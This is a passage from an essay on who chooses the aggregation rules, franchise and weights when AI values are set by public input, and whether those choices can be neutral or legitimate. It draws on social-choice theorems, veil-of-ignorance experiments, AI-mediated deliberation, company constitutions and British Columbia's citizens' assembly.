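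These options give a designer control only if the designer knows which ones lead to the wanted result. Gerrymandering, one of Baum's main examples, meets this condition unusually well, because the people who draw electoral districts know how each neighbourhood voted last time. A company consulting the public about AI for the first time has no such record, although a pilot or an opinion poll can provide a rough one. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's aggregate values in a way the person acting prefers. This would include a designer who chose equal weights on principle and happened to like the result. He accepts that some manipulation is good, and suggests the campaign for women's suffrage as an example. Calling a choice manipulation in his sense therefore does not show that the designer abused their discretion.

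### How much control did Anthropic and OpenAI have?

Anthropic's organisers had some of what they needed to control the result. Pilots had shown them roughly what people would submit, and they had several defensible ways to select statements. But one formula scored all 275 statements, so lowering the cut-off to admit a particular statement would also have admitted every statement that scored higher than it. Moderation gave them more control, because CIP could read each submission and decide on it separately. Outsiders could object to these decisions only after the researchers had trained the models.

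At OpenAI, the internal reviewers met all four conditions. They knew what participants preferred, considered each proposal on its own, could give respectable reasons for adopting or delaying it, and answered to nobody outside the company. This gave them full control over what to block, but less over what they could present as the public's wish, because that still required some support in the participants' answers.

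Participants in both experiments broadly agreed. If they really held similar views, the choice of rule gave the organisers little influence over the result. But the questions and filters may have produced the agreement by excluding divisive material.

Outsiders could test how much the choice of rule mattered by repeating the selection from Anthropic's published votes with simple majorities, more opinion groups or different cut-offs, and counting how many principles remain. If nearly all do, the choice mattered little, but the results could still agree because of the questions participants were asked.

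To test that, readers who had not seen the votes could mark which of the 275 statements involve giving up one good thing for another. If participants agreed on these trade-offs about as often as on the other statements, the agreement was probably real. If they split on the trade-offs and agreed on the rest, much of the agreement came from having few trade-offs on the list. The two rejected seed statements that trade off the common good against individual liberty both divided the groups. This suggests that the shortage of trade-offs explains much of the agreement, but two statements are too few to settle it.

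Testing the effects of the moderation and the participant screening would require new votes, because nobody voted on the 852 removed submissions and people who didn't follow AI news could not take part. A new panel, recruited without the screening, could vote on a random sample of the removed statements mixed with accepted ones. If the panel split much more on the removed statements, moderation had helped to produce the agreement. Comparing the votes of panel members who follow AI news with the votes of those who don't would test the screening.

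Researchers could recalculate OpenAI's CoVal scores with a square root instead of the fourth root and count how often a different answer comes first. They should use the first study's answers, which were meant to reflect different opinions, rather than the follow-up's rewrites of a single answer. If the top answer rarely changed even then, the choice of formula gave OpenAI little influence over which answer ranked first.

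### The designer compared with a single ruler

Baum notes that an AI aligned with one person can count as a social choice in which only that person has standing. That person needs none of the four conditions for control. They don't have to predict anyone's views or find a principle to cite, and they can change the AI's behaviour whenever they change their mind. If one person owned the town's assistant and wanted it to refuse all medical questions, it would. A councillor who controlled only the voting rule could not get that policy, because it was not among the three that residents ranked. A councillor who also controlled the ballot could add it, but would still have to win votes for it or remove the policies residents liked better.

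Designers also usually have to apply one rule to many questions. Suppose a designer can choose between two rules that give different results on five out of 20 questions, and is equally likely to prefer either result on each of the five. A designer who has seen all the votes can pick the rule that gives more of the results they prefer, and will get 3.4 of the five on average, compared with 2.5 for a rule picked at random. A designer who could choose a rule separately for each question, as OpenAI's reviewers in effect could, would get all five. A person whose values the AI adopted would get the result they prefer on all 20.

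A designer can avoid blame more easily than a single ruler who dictates an AI's values, because the designer can tell critics that the public chose those values. Baum compares this with authoritarian governments that hold sham elections to appear legitimate. The comparison fits best where the designer also decides whose values count. A designer who counts only their own values is a single ruler, and one who can limit the count to allies has nearly as much power.

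## Can the choices be made neutrally?

A designer accused of favouring allies can reply that the choices were neutral. A choice of franchise, weights or rule is neutral if it does not depend on which values the designer wants to prevail. This is a modest standard, because a neutral choice can still change the result, as a coin toss can. But a designer who met it would not be steering the result, and there are several proposals for meeting it.

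### Proving that only one rule will do

A mathematical result nearly settles which rule to use when there are only two options. May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind. The last condition means that if an option is winning or tied and a voter switches to it, it becomes the sole winner.

*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) sketches the proof. If two options have equal support, a rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike must produce a tie. Now suppose X has 60 supporters and Y has 40, but the rule lets Y win. Since the rule treats the options alike, it must also let X win when X has 40 supporters and Y has 60. If 20 of Y's supporters then switch to X, X must become the sole winner. But X now has 60 supporters and Y has 40, the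 case in which the rule lets Y win, so no such rule can exist.

The theorem applies only once someone has decided who can vote. Its conditions also require equal weights and forbid any bias towards the status quo. A town that wants its safety rules to be hard to repeal, and so requires a two-thirds vote, has a reason to reject the condition against status quo bias.

With three or more options, no list of conditions has won similar acceptance, though Holliday and Pacuit come close for exactly three. They add two main conditions to May's. The first is that a new voter who ranks the winner first must not make it lose. The second is that if X would win without Y in the race, and X beats Y head to head, then X and Y must not both lose when Y is added. Together with some technical conditions, these single out a rule called Minimax, except when there are ties. Minimax elects the option whose worst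 head-to-head defeat is the smallest. In the earlier example of 23 voters with a cycle, B's only defeat is by a single vote, so Minimax elects B.

However, Holliday and Pacuit note that other lists of conditions single out the Borda count, which elects C on the same ballots, and successive elimination, which elects A. Whichever of the three options a designer wanted, they could therefore cite a theorem in favour of the rule that elects it. Holliday and Pacuit leave open which list is preferable, so the designer still has to use their own judgement to choose one.

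### Choosing without knowing your place

In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls proposed a different test, arguing that people should choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, the veil keeps them from knowing their own social status, race, gender, abilities or education, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage.

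The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar set-up in the 1950s, but he reached a different conclusion. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of becoming any of n people. If uᵢ is person i's welfare, the chooser's expected welfare is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is simply the average. A rational chooser should therefore pick the policy with the highest average welfare. Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assign such probabilities. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position they might end up in, and so would judge inequalities by how well the worst-off people do.

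Suppose one policy for an assistant gives four equally large groups welfare of 2, 6, 12 and 16, and another gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first because its average is higher, at 9 against 6.5. Rawls's chooser takes the second because the worst-off group gets 5 instead of 2. Neither chooser is biased towards any group. They disagree because Harsanyi and Rawls gave them different information and different attitudes to uncertainty, so whoever designs the veil influences what people choose behind it. The designer also decides whom the chooser might turn out to be. If the chooser in the poultry example might turn out to be one of the 600 hens, larger living areas become much more attractive.

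In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that AI developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, instead of deciding which morality is true and building it in. He proposed the veil of ignorance as one way to find them.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people and analysed 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group with three other players, who were really bots. Some fields had more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant: collect as many trees as possible, by helping players with dense fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before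 they knew which field they would get, and the others already knew.

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to choose to help the disadvantaged. In the two largest, with about 890 people each, the odds of this choice were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as in the comparison group. Odds 2.6 times as high would, for example, raise support from 40% to 63%. The researchers assigned the fields at random, which gave participants equal chances of each, as in Harsanyi's set-up. Most people behind the veil still chose to help the disadvantaged, as Rawls had predicted.

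People who chose behind the veil were also more likely to stand by their choice. After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would want in another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some people who had chosen the principle of helping the disadvantaged now had a field where it would cost them money. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

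These results support the veil as a way to reduce self-interest, but the researchers still had to decide what participants could choose and how to describe it. They offered only two principles. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the group's total, but participants could not choose that here. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of who would gain, but the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil then had no significant effect. With 235 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but the result suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" influenced people's choices.

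The experimental veil also hid only which field each participant would get. A designer may have nothing personal to gain from an AI's rules and still want particular values to prevail. Rawls's veil hides the choosers' values too, but real people cannot forget theirs. In the first study, participants' political views predicted little of what they chose. That is encouraging, but dividing trees is less politically charged than deciding what an assistant should tell a teenager about contraception.

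### Voting on the rule

The designer could also let people vote on the aggregation rule, but that vote would need a rule as well. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock noticed in 1962 that, when people choose how to make constitutional decisions, "the same issue is confronted all over again".

A rule might escape this regress if people using it to choose among rules would choose it. Suppose the town's 55 residents vote on which of the five rules from the earlier example to use, and care only about which policy it will produce. Each rule produces a different policy, so the residents rank the rules as they ranked the policies. A plurality vote then selects plurality, a Borda count selects the Borda count, and the same holds for the other three rules. Since all five pass the test, it doesn't narrow the choice, and whoever picks the rule for the vote in effect picks the policy.

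Whether a rule selects itself also depends on which rival rules are on the ballot. If nobody nominates successive elimination, the remaining four rules elect A, B, D and E. A Borda count over those four gives 98 points to E, which pairwise majority elects, and 93 to D, which the Borda count elects, so the Borda count selects pairwise majority instead of itself. Ranked pairs can fail in the same way. On the 23 ballots with a cycle, it elects B, while successive elimination elects A. Twelve of those 23 voters prefer A to B, so if they use ranked pairs to choose between the two rules, successive elimination wins by 12 to 11.

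Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that this problem is general. Among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimity, only dictatorships would choose themselves whatever people's preferences and whatever the rival rules. A dictator can always keep the dictatorship, since no other rule will give them anything they like better. A later paper, *Self-selective social choice functions*, adds a constitution that excludes inefficient rival rules before the vote, but someone has to write that constitution.

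Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, require only that a rule survive a vote to replace it, not that it choose itself. They study yes-or-no decisions in which a change passes if it gets at least a certain number of votes, and they call a threshold self-stable if no other threshold would get enough votes to replace it. People vote on the threshold before they know which changes they will support. Once they know, a vote on the threshold would not matter, because the supporters of a change with enough votes to pass can also block a higher threshold, and the supporters of a change with too few votes cannot lower it.

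If everyone is equally likely to want change, majority rule is stable, and with an odd number of voters it is the only stable threshold. But when people differ, there may be no stable threshold. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five people prefer a threshold of two votes, one prefers three and one prefers four. If the threshold is two, the two people who want a higher one have enough votes to raise it to three. If it is three, the other three people can lower it to two again. Every other threshold can also be voted out.

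A group can solve this by using majority rule for ordinary business and requiring unanimity to change that rule. This arrangement is always stable, because at least one person will object to a higher threshold and at least one to a lower one. Requiring less than unanimity to change the rule may not protect it. California required a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55% by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4% of the vote.

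This result is useful to a company that wants its rules to last, but a rule can last without being neutral. Barberà and Jackson say they are not trying to show which constitutions are better, and their model takes the voters and the questions as given. With hundreds of millions of users, a unanimity requirement would in practice make the starting rule permanent, so who chose it would matter even more.

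### Lotteries and advance commitments

If no reason for a choice is neutral, the designer could leave the choice to chance. The simplest lottery draws one voter at random and adopts that person's favourite option. In 1977 Gibbard proved that, with three or more options and no ties in people's rankings, this is the only rule that treats voters alike, respects unanimity and under which no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. But on the 55 ballots, A is the most likely winner, with a probability of 33%, although 37 residents rank it last. E would beat every other policy head to head but wins only 11% of the time.

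Drawing a rule at random instead of a voter gives each of the five policies a 20% chance. But the designer decides which rules go into the draw. Adding Minimax and Copeland's rule, which are respectable and both elect E, would raise E's chance from 20% to about 43% (three in seven).

A rule can also select several winners instead of one. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, show that when voters may rank options as equal, such rules can remove the incentive to misreport only by being indecisive. Someone then has to break the ties, by lot or by judgement.

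Lotteries over people are most useful for choosing a panel to represent a larger public. A draw favours nobody on the list, but the designer still supplies the list. The draw also has to be final, or the designer could redraw and keep the most convenient panel. If 55% of the public support a proposal, a random panel of 100 will have a majority against it about 13% of the time. With five draws, the designer would have about an even chance of getting at least one such panel.

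The same reasoning applies to every other decision. A designer who commits to the franchise, weights, rule and cut-offs before seeing anyone's input can no longer choose them after learning what people want. In the earlier example with four candidates, seeing the votes before choosing between two rules raised the chance that the designer's favourite would win from 25% to 31%. Committing in advance, with no knowledge of the votes, returns the chance to 25%. If an opinion poll lets the designer guess correctly three times out of four which of the two rules would elect the favourite, the chance is 28%. Advance commitment therefore works best when designers know least about the public's views. Running pilots first, as Anthropic did, weakens this protection.

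Committing to a plan in advance can also lock in mistakes. Anthropic's researchers adjusted their training after the first models were far too apologetic. Keeping to the original plan would have been more neutral but would have produced a worse chatbot. A company could decide in advance what kinds of fault would justify a change and who would have to approve it, but it cannot foresee every fault.

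### Handing the choice to a machine

Baum argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the AI because they must first tell it how to decide. His argument applies to two versions of the hope that an AI could choose better than its designers. In a 2012 proposal that Baum cites, Muehlhauser and Helm observed that every moral theory humans have devised faces significant objections and suggested that a superintelligence might find a better one. Yudkowsky hoped that the extrapolated people in CEV would revise its starting procedure.

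Even if extrapolated people approved the starting procedure, their approval would be weak evidence that it was neutral. Each of the five rules selected itself when applied to the town's ballots, and each electorate in the poultry example would have kept its own franchise. The evidence would be stronger if very different starting procedures all led to the same revised one, but nobody knows how to run the extrapolation even once.

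Existing systems have a more limited task. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, whose results were published in *Science* in 2024, writes statements that people with different opinions can accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* People in groups of up to five each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs. Participants then rank the statements they receive and criticize the winner, and the system writes revised versions for another vote.

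*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Its description of the sample as representative is only partly right. According to Tessler and colleagues, the 2,110 people whose answers trained the system were a convenience sample with too few people over 65, and the developers repeated their tests on a separate, representative sample. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

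This is good evidence that a machine can help small groups find common ground. It does not show that the machine is neutral, because the developers made several choices that affect which statements win:

- **The rule.** An earlier version of the system tried a range of rules, from counting everyone's satisfaction equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Tessler and colleagues point out that adjusting the rule could deliberately give minorities more influence.
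- **The predictions.** The second model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. If three of five people prefer one draft and the model misreads one of them, the other draft wins the simulated vote by three to two.
- **The drafts.** The developers prevented exact repeats but did nothing else to make the drafts cover a range of views. If no draft expresses a minority's position, no voting rule can select it.
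- **The training data.** Participants' rankings trained the predictions, and statements that participants rated highly trained the drafting model, so earlier participants' tastes affect what later groups can choose.

The developers also chose the goal of maximising consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an objection by Volpe, who argues that a system built for this goal may conflict with Habermas's theory, since he did not think discussion should be organised to produce agreement. A group whose members have discovered why they disagree may have deliberated well, but the machine would still look for a statement that most of them could endorse.

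For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, the tables could form ten clusters, and the Habermas Machine could be used to find common ground at each level. People could check the intermediate statements, but someone would have to decide who sits with whom. If each stage followed its majority, a view with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters would win with 216 supporters out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine is designed to find compromise, so it might do better than this, but the seating would still affect the result.

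Using AI in the process can also change who has a say. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI assisted it. The effect was strongest among people who distrusted AI, so the people with the most reason to question an AI company's rules may be the most likely to stay away.

Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, in which a language model helps to produce a short list of statements instead of a single one for everyone. As *Habermolt* (2026) puts it, the statements "proportionally represent free-form opinions". Roughly, if five statements are to represent 100 people, any 20 who share a view should be able to find it on the list. This protects minorities better than a search for consensus does. Designers must still choose the list's length and rely on a model to judge how well each statement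 fits each person. An assistant that has to answer a question also cannot act on five conflicting statements at once.

### Keeping only what survives every test

Designers who cannot justify one combination of franchise, weights and rule could try many and adopt only the proposals that pass under all of them. Suppose the company whose assistant ranks job applicants is considering two proposals. The first, Notice, would require the company to tell applicants that an AI had ranked them. The second, Gaps, would stop the assistant from marking applicants down for gaps in their work history.

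The company tests two electorates, the home country alone and all countries together. In the home country, 17 of 20 applicants and 28 of 80 other people support Gaps. In all countries together, 71 of 80 applicants and 169 of 320 others do. The company first counts everyone equally, then counts each applicant three times because applicants have more at stake. It tries both a simple majority and a two-thirds requirement.

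| Franchise and weights | Support for Notice | Support for Gaps | Gaps by simple majority | Gaps by two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country, equal votes | 86% | 45% | Fails | Fails |
| Home country, applicants count triple | 87% | 56% | Passes | Fails |
| All countries, equal votes | 82% | 60% | Passes | Fails |
| All countries, applicants count triple | 83% | 68% | Passes | Passes |

Notice passes all eight tests, so nobody can say the company got it adopted by picking a convenient test. Gaps passes only four, so the company could honestly report that the public's view of it depends on whom the company asks and how it counts them.

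The company still chooses the list of tests. If it dropped the home-country vote and the two-thirds requirement, Gaps would pass every remaining test. If it required unanimity, Notice would fail as well. A fair list would include any combination that a reasonable critic might defend, but people will disagree about who is reasonable. The method also favours proposals that hardly anyone opposes, which tend to need a vote least.

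Gaps poses a bigger problem. The opposite rule, which would allow the assistant to mark applicants down for gaps in their work history, passes only one of the eight tests. Neither rule qualifies, but people with gaps will keep applying for jobs, and the assistant must either count the gaps or ignore them. Declining to rank these applicants could lose them the job. If the company adopts no rule, the outcome depends on whatever the model learned elsewhere in training. A supporter of the existing behaviour could therefore keep asking for more tests, knowing that each one makes change less likely.

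Publishing the disagreement, as Hitzig and colleagues did in the full version of CoVal, helps outsiders see which questions remain open, but it does not determine which answer a model should give.

The company could instead offer several settings and let people choose. This works well when the choice mainly affects the person who makes it, such as whether to block nudity on their own phone. The company still decides which settings to offer and which one applies to people who never open the menu, so it has the most influence over them.

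Offering several defaults works badly for Gaps, because employers would choose the setting and applicants would bear the consequences. The company could instead let the public in each country set the default for jobs there. But people who lost the vote would still live under a rule they rejected. The company would also have to decide which country's default applied when an employer in Germany considered an applicant in Kenya for a remote job.

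## Who could make the choices legitimately?

A German employer and a Kenyan job applicant may never agree that a rule for the assistant is neutral, but they could still agree that a particular body had the right to make it. A choice is legitimate if someone with the standing to make it does so through a process that those affected have reason to accept. When a judge settles a disputed will, the relative who doesn't get the house can usually accept that the judge was entitled to decide.

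### What gives a chooser standing

Suppose the town's council adopts the Borda count for votes on its assistant because it likes compromises. The Borda count helps policies that many residents rank second, so the choice isn't neutral. But the residents elected the council to run the clinic and the schools, so they have authorised it to decide. The council can also argue publicly that compromises keep the peace in a small town, and people on either side of the dispute about teenagers can assess that reason. If the council said instead that it wanted Counsel to win, it would persuade only those who already want Counsel.

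Residents can contest the choice at a meeting, or elect councillors who promise a different rule. The councillors also gain nothing personally from the Borda count. If one of them owned the company that sells the assistant, and compromises were cheaper to program, residents would have good reason to want someone else to choose. Several American states have moved the drawing of electoral districts from legislators to independent commissions for the same reason.

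Each of these safeguards makes up for weaknesses in the others. Baum warns that a designer can pick the convenient option and then cite a respectable principle, so a public reason is worth more from someone who has nothing to gain. People also need a way to withdraw their authorisation from a council that abuses it. Authorisation brings back the boundary problem, because somebody must decide who may give it. Revision makes this less serious, because a body with an imperfect founding can become more acceptable if the people it left out can later join and change its rules.

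### Fair procedure or good results

Philosophers disagree about why anyone should accept a decision they think is wrong. Thomas Christiano argues that democracy has authority because, when people disagree about justice, an equal say treats them as equals in a way that everyone can see. Richard Arneson judges procedures by their results, and thinks power should go to whoever would use it to produce the best ones. Suppose a panel of experts would get two of 20 safety rules wrong, and a citizens' assembly would get four wrong. On Arneson's view the experts should write the rules, but someone who cares more about an equal say might accept the assembly's two extra mistakes.

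In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund objects to both positions. He argues that if fairness were all that mattered, tossing a coin between two policies would be as good as voting on them. He also denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to command, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He concludes that a procedure has authority if it tends to do better than chance and is acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

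The appeal to results works best where people agree on how to judge them. A rule that lets an assistant give fatal doses of a medicine is a bad rule, whoever voted for it. Results can't settle whether hens should have a vote in the same way, because anyone judging the outcome has to use the values in dispute. If a company defends its choice of franchise by pointing to good results, it is judging those results by its own values. Experts therefore have a strong claim to rule out disasters, but a much weaker one to choose among franchises, weights and rules that reasonable people would defend.

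### Companies that write their own rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes itself as "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and thanks its external reviewers. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen, including the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, a California judge and a Vatican official. Anthropic decided what to do with their advice. Zittrain said Anthropic had been open that the document is not a constitution in the legal sense of "constitutive and flowing from the governed".

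The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein makes the same point more critically. Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* quotes him as writing that the document "lacks a traditional source of legitimacy". He calls it a set of private norms imposed from above that only code and training can enforce, with no outside court or popular will behind them.

Anthropic does better at giving reasons. Its constitution explains the company's intentions at length, and Anthropic argues that publishing it lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour and send useful feedback. Anthropic also invited outsiders to criticise the document. In response, *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommended that Anthropic anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law.

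This would give critics a standard that the company had not written. But borrowing from outside sources still leaves the company a lot of discretion. As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts, the 2023 version already drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service, and Anthropic had picked the sources. Outsiders would gain more if somebody other than Anthropic could rule on whether the company had followed the human rights standard.

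Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The company spent five to six months on it, consulted experts and then gave the public six weeks to comment (Khaleej Times, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, listed open questions, such as how the AI should treat someone in a sensitive state. He said Microsoft would use the code to train its models after the consultation.

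Asking for comments on a draft gives people a better chance to change it than asking after adoption. But this draft also rejects the idea that AI models might deserve welfare or have rights, while Anthropic's constitution says the company is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. If digital minds could one day feel, rejecting that idea would be a decision about who counts. Members of the public could object within the six weeks, but Microsoft would decide whether to change the draft in response.

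### Amodei's answer and its critics

In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted that Congress had not required commercial developers to test their systems for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves.

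Amodei returned to the subject on 25 November 2026, in a post on X. Axios had reported that some people at Anthropic thought advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei rejected that view. He wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He sided firmly with procedure over results, comparing the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a central authority might decide faster but speed would not justify giving up self-government.

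Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* compares the post with Amodei's earlier remarks. In February 2026 he suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this yet "because the legislative process is so slow". In September he told CBS that he favoured some kind of oversight or joint governance by a combination of democratically elected governments, and that arranging it would take years. Yet he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027, so the companies might make the most important decisions before any democratic process was ready.

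The February remark puts speed ahead of authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with the November post. Amodei has a partial defence, because Claude already answers questions every day and somebody has to decide how it should behave until governments are ready. We accept temporary authority in other cases, such as a caretaker government before an election. But a caretaker government knows when the election is and hands over to whoever wins. In these remarks Amodei set no date and did not say which decisions Anthropic would give up.

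Amodei's critics also question his stake in the outcome. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) suggests that he wants the kind of regulation that Anthropic can afford. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safety and regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. Approval by lawmakers is weaker evidence of legitimacy if the companies they oversee helped to elect them, even if Amodei sincerely believes in regulation. Anthropic also has public shareholders to satisfy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that the company made its stock market debut a week before the November post.

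In *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, Bolt (2026) considers it acceptable that nobody elected Amodei. One could argue that customers authorise a company by buying its product and can withdraw their support by switching to a competitor. This argument works reasonably well for someone choosing a chatbot to help with a novel, but badly for job applicants, who are not the customers and may not know which company's model rejected them.

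### When consultation lends cover

A company without authorisation can still ask the public for advice, as Meta did in its community forums. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. A second forum, in 2023, asked about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. Participants read briefing materials, discussed the issues in small groups online and answered the same survey before and afterwards, so the organisers could see how discussion had changed participants' minds.

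Meta picked the subjects, participants could answer only the survey questions that the organisers had written, and their answers were advisory. In the 2023 forum, most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew what they were talking to. Meta had already released chatbots with celebrity personas that September, so the result did not require it to change course. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who worked on governance at Meta, calls the programme one of the most ambitious by any private company and says it has grown into an industry-wide consortium. But he names no product decision that the forums changed, so it is hard to tell whether Meta used them to make choices or to explain choices it had already made.

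Research inside other companies suggests that this pattern is common. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed twelve industry practitioners and experts about public participation in commercial AI labs for *Going Public* (2023). The interviewees mostly thought participation was worthwhile, but they described it as expensive and scattered among separate teams. They worried about exploiting participants, and their companies had little incentive to be open about their work. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. Twelve interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and the study predates the Anthropic and OpenAI experiments. OpenAI's consultation fits the conclusion because the company's own reviewers made the final decisions. Anthropic's 2023 experiment fits less well because participants'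 votes determined which statements went into the constitution of a research model.

A harsher criticism is that such consultations do harm. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation in the middle and warned that it was window dressing without a guarantee that officials would act on people's views. A company that has consulted 1,000 people can tell its critics that the public has spoken, even if it asked only about matters where it was willing to give way.

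Obsolete makes this charge against the labs, calling public input "market research" because the companies decide whether and how to use it, and because they ask people how to adjust AI without asking whether to build it. The second complaint is fair, since a vote on how a chatbot should behave could not have stopped the company from building it. But consulting people on a narrow question can improve the answer, and OpenAI did reword its rule on political content.

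Critics could more easily tell whether a company was taking a public forum's advice or using it to justify a decision already made if the company announced beforehand how it would respond to each result. Meta, for example, could have promised that if most participants in any of the four countries opposed human-like chatbots, it would either withdraw its celebrity personas or publish its reasons for keeping them within a month.

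### British Columbia's assembly

The Canadian province of British Columbia went much further in 2004, when its government let ordinary citizens choose an aggregation rule for real elections. The province had reason to doubt its existing rule, plurality in each district. In 1996 one party won a majority of seats with fewer votes than its main rival. In 2001 that rival won 77 of the 79 seats with 57.6% of the vote. A proportional share would have been about 45 seats, so the new government had roughly 30 extra seats because of the existing rule and was badly placed to judge whether to replace it.

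It handed the question to a citizens' assembly of 160 members and a chair. The organisers invited people from the electoral register and drew lots among those interested, taking one man and one woman from each district. The draw produced no Indigenous members, so the organisers added two. The members spent several weekends learning how electoral systems work, then held 50 public hearings and received about 1,600 written submissions.

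In the autumn the assembly worked out two alternatives in detail. Its members voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote over a system that mixed local seats with party lists. Under the single transferable vote, each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. Candidates who reach a quota of votes are elected. Their surplus votes, and the votes of eliminated candidates, pass to those voters' next choices. The assembly voted 146 to 7 to recommend this system to the province.

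The recommendation went straight to a referendum, so politicians could not amend it. In May 2005 it won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, almost exactly the result that had given the government its landslide. The reform still failed, because the government had required 60% of the vote as well as majorities in 60% of the districts.

The citizens therefore controlled the choice of the new rule but not the conditions for adopting it. The government had also limited the assembly to proposals on how votes become seats, so members could not propose, for example, giving some decisions to citizens' assemblies instead of the legislature. The threshold gave each vote against change one and a half times the weight of a vote for it, because it took 60 supporters to outvote 40 opponents.

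A high threshold is defensible for a rule that should outlast any one government, and the government had set it before the assembly made its recommendation. Support for the same system also fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009. But the threshold protected the existing rule, which had served the government very well and had never had to win 60% in a referendum itself. A fully separate process would have let someone other than the government set the threshold.

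The assembly is still good evidence that laypeople can handle a technical choice. Its members understood the alternatives well enough to develop two of them, and they almost unanimously chose one. Fred Cutler and colleagues found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, partly because they saw its members as people like themselves. Knowing who had made the choice gave voters with no time to study electoral systems a reason to accept it.

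### Frazier's council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes something similar for AI constitutions. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. It would choose three model constitutions, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train the models they sold to the government on one of them. The next council could keep, amend or replace the three.

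The council would choose from constitutions written by others. AI companies, a few research organisations, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI systems, would check that submissions had the key components and posed no undue risks. It would also play a central part in preparing the briefing and could call the council back if AI capabilities changed. The table compares the plan with British Columbia's.

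| Decision | British Columbia | Frazier's council |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Registered voters, chosen by lot within each district | A representative group of 100 Americans |
| Who sets the options | The assembly, within the government's limits | Companies, research organisations and petitioners, with CAISI checking submissions |
| How much each vote counts | Equally in the assembly, but votes against change counted for more in the referendum | Presumably equally |
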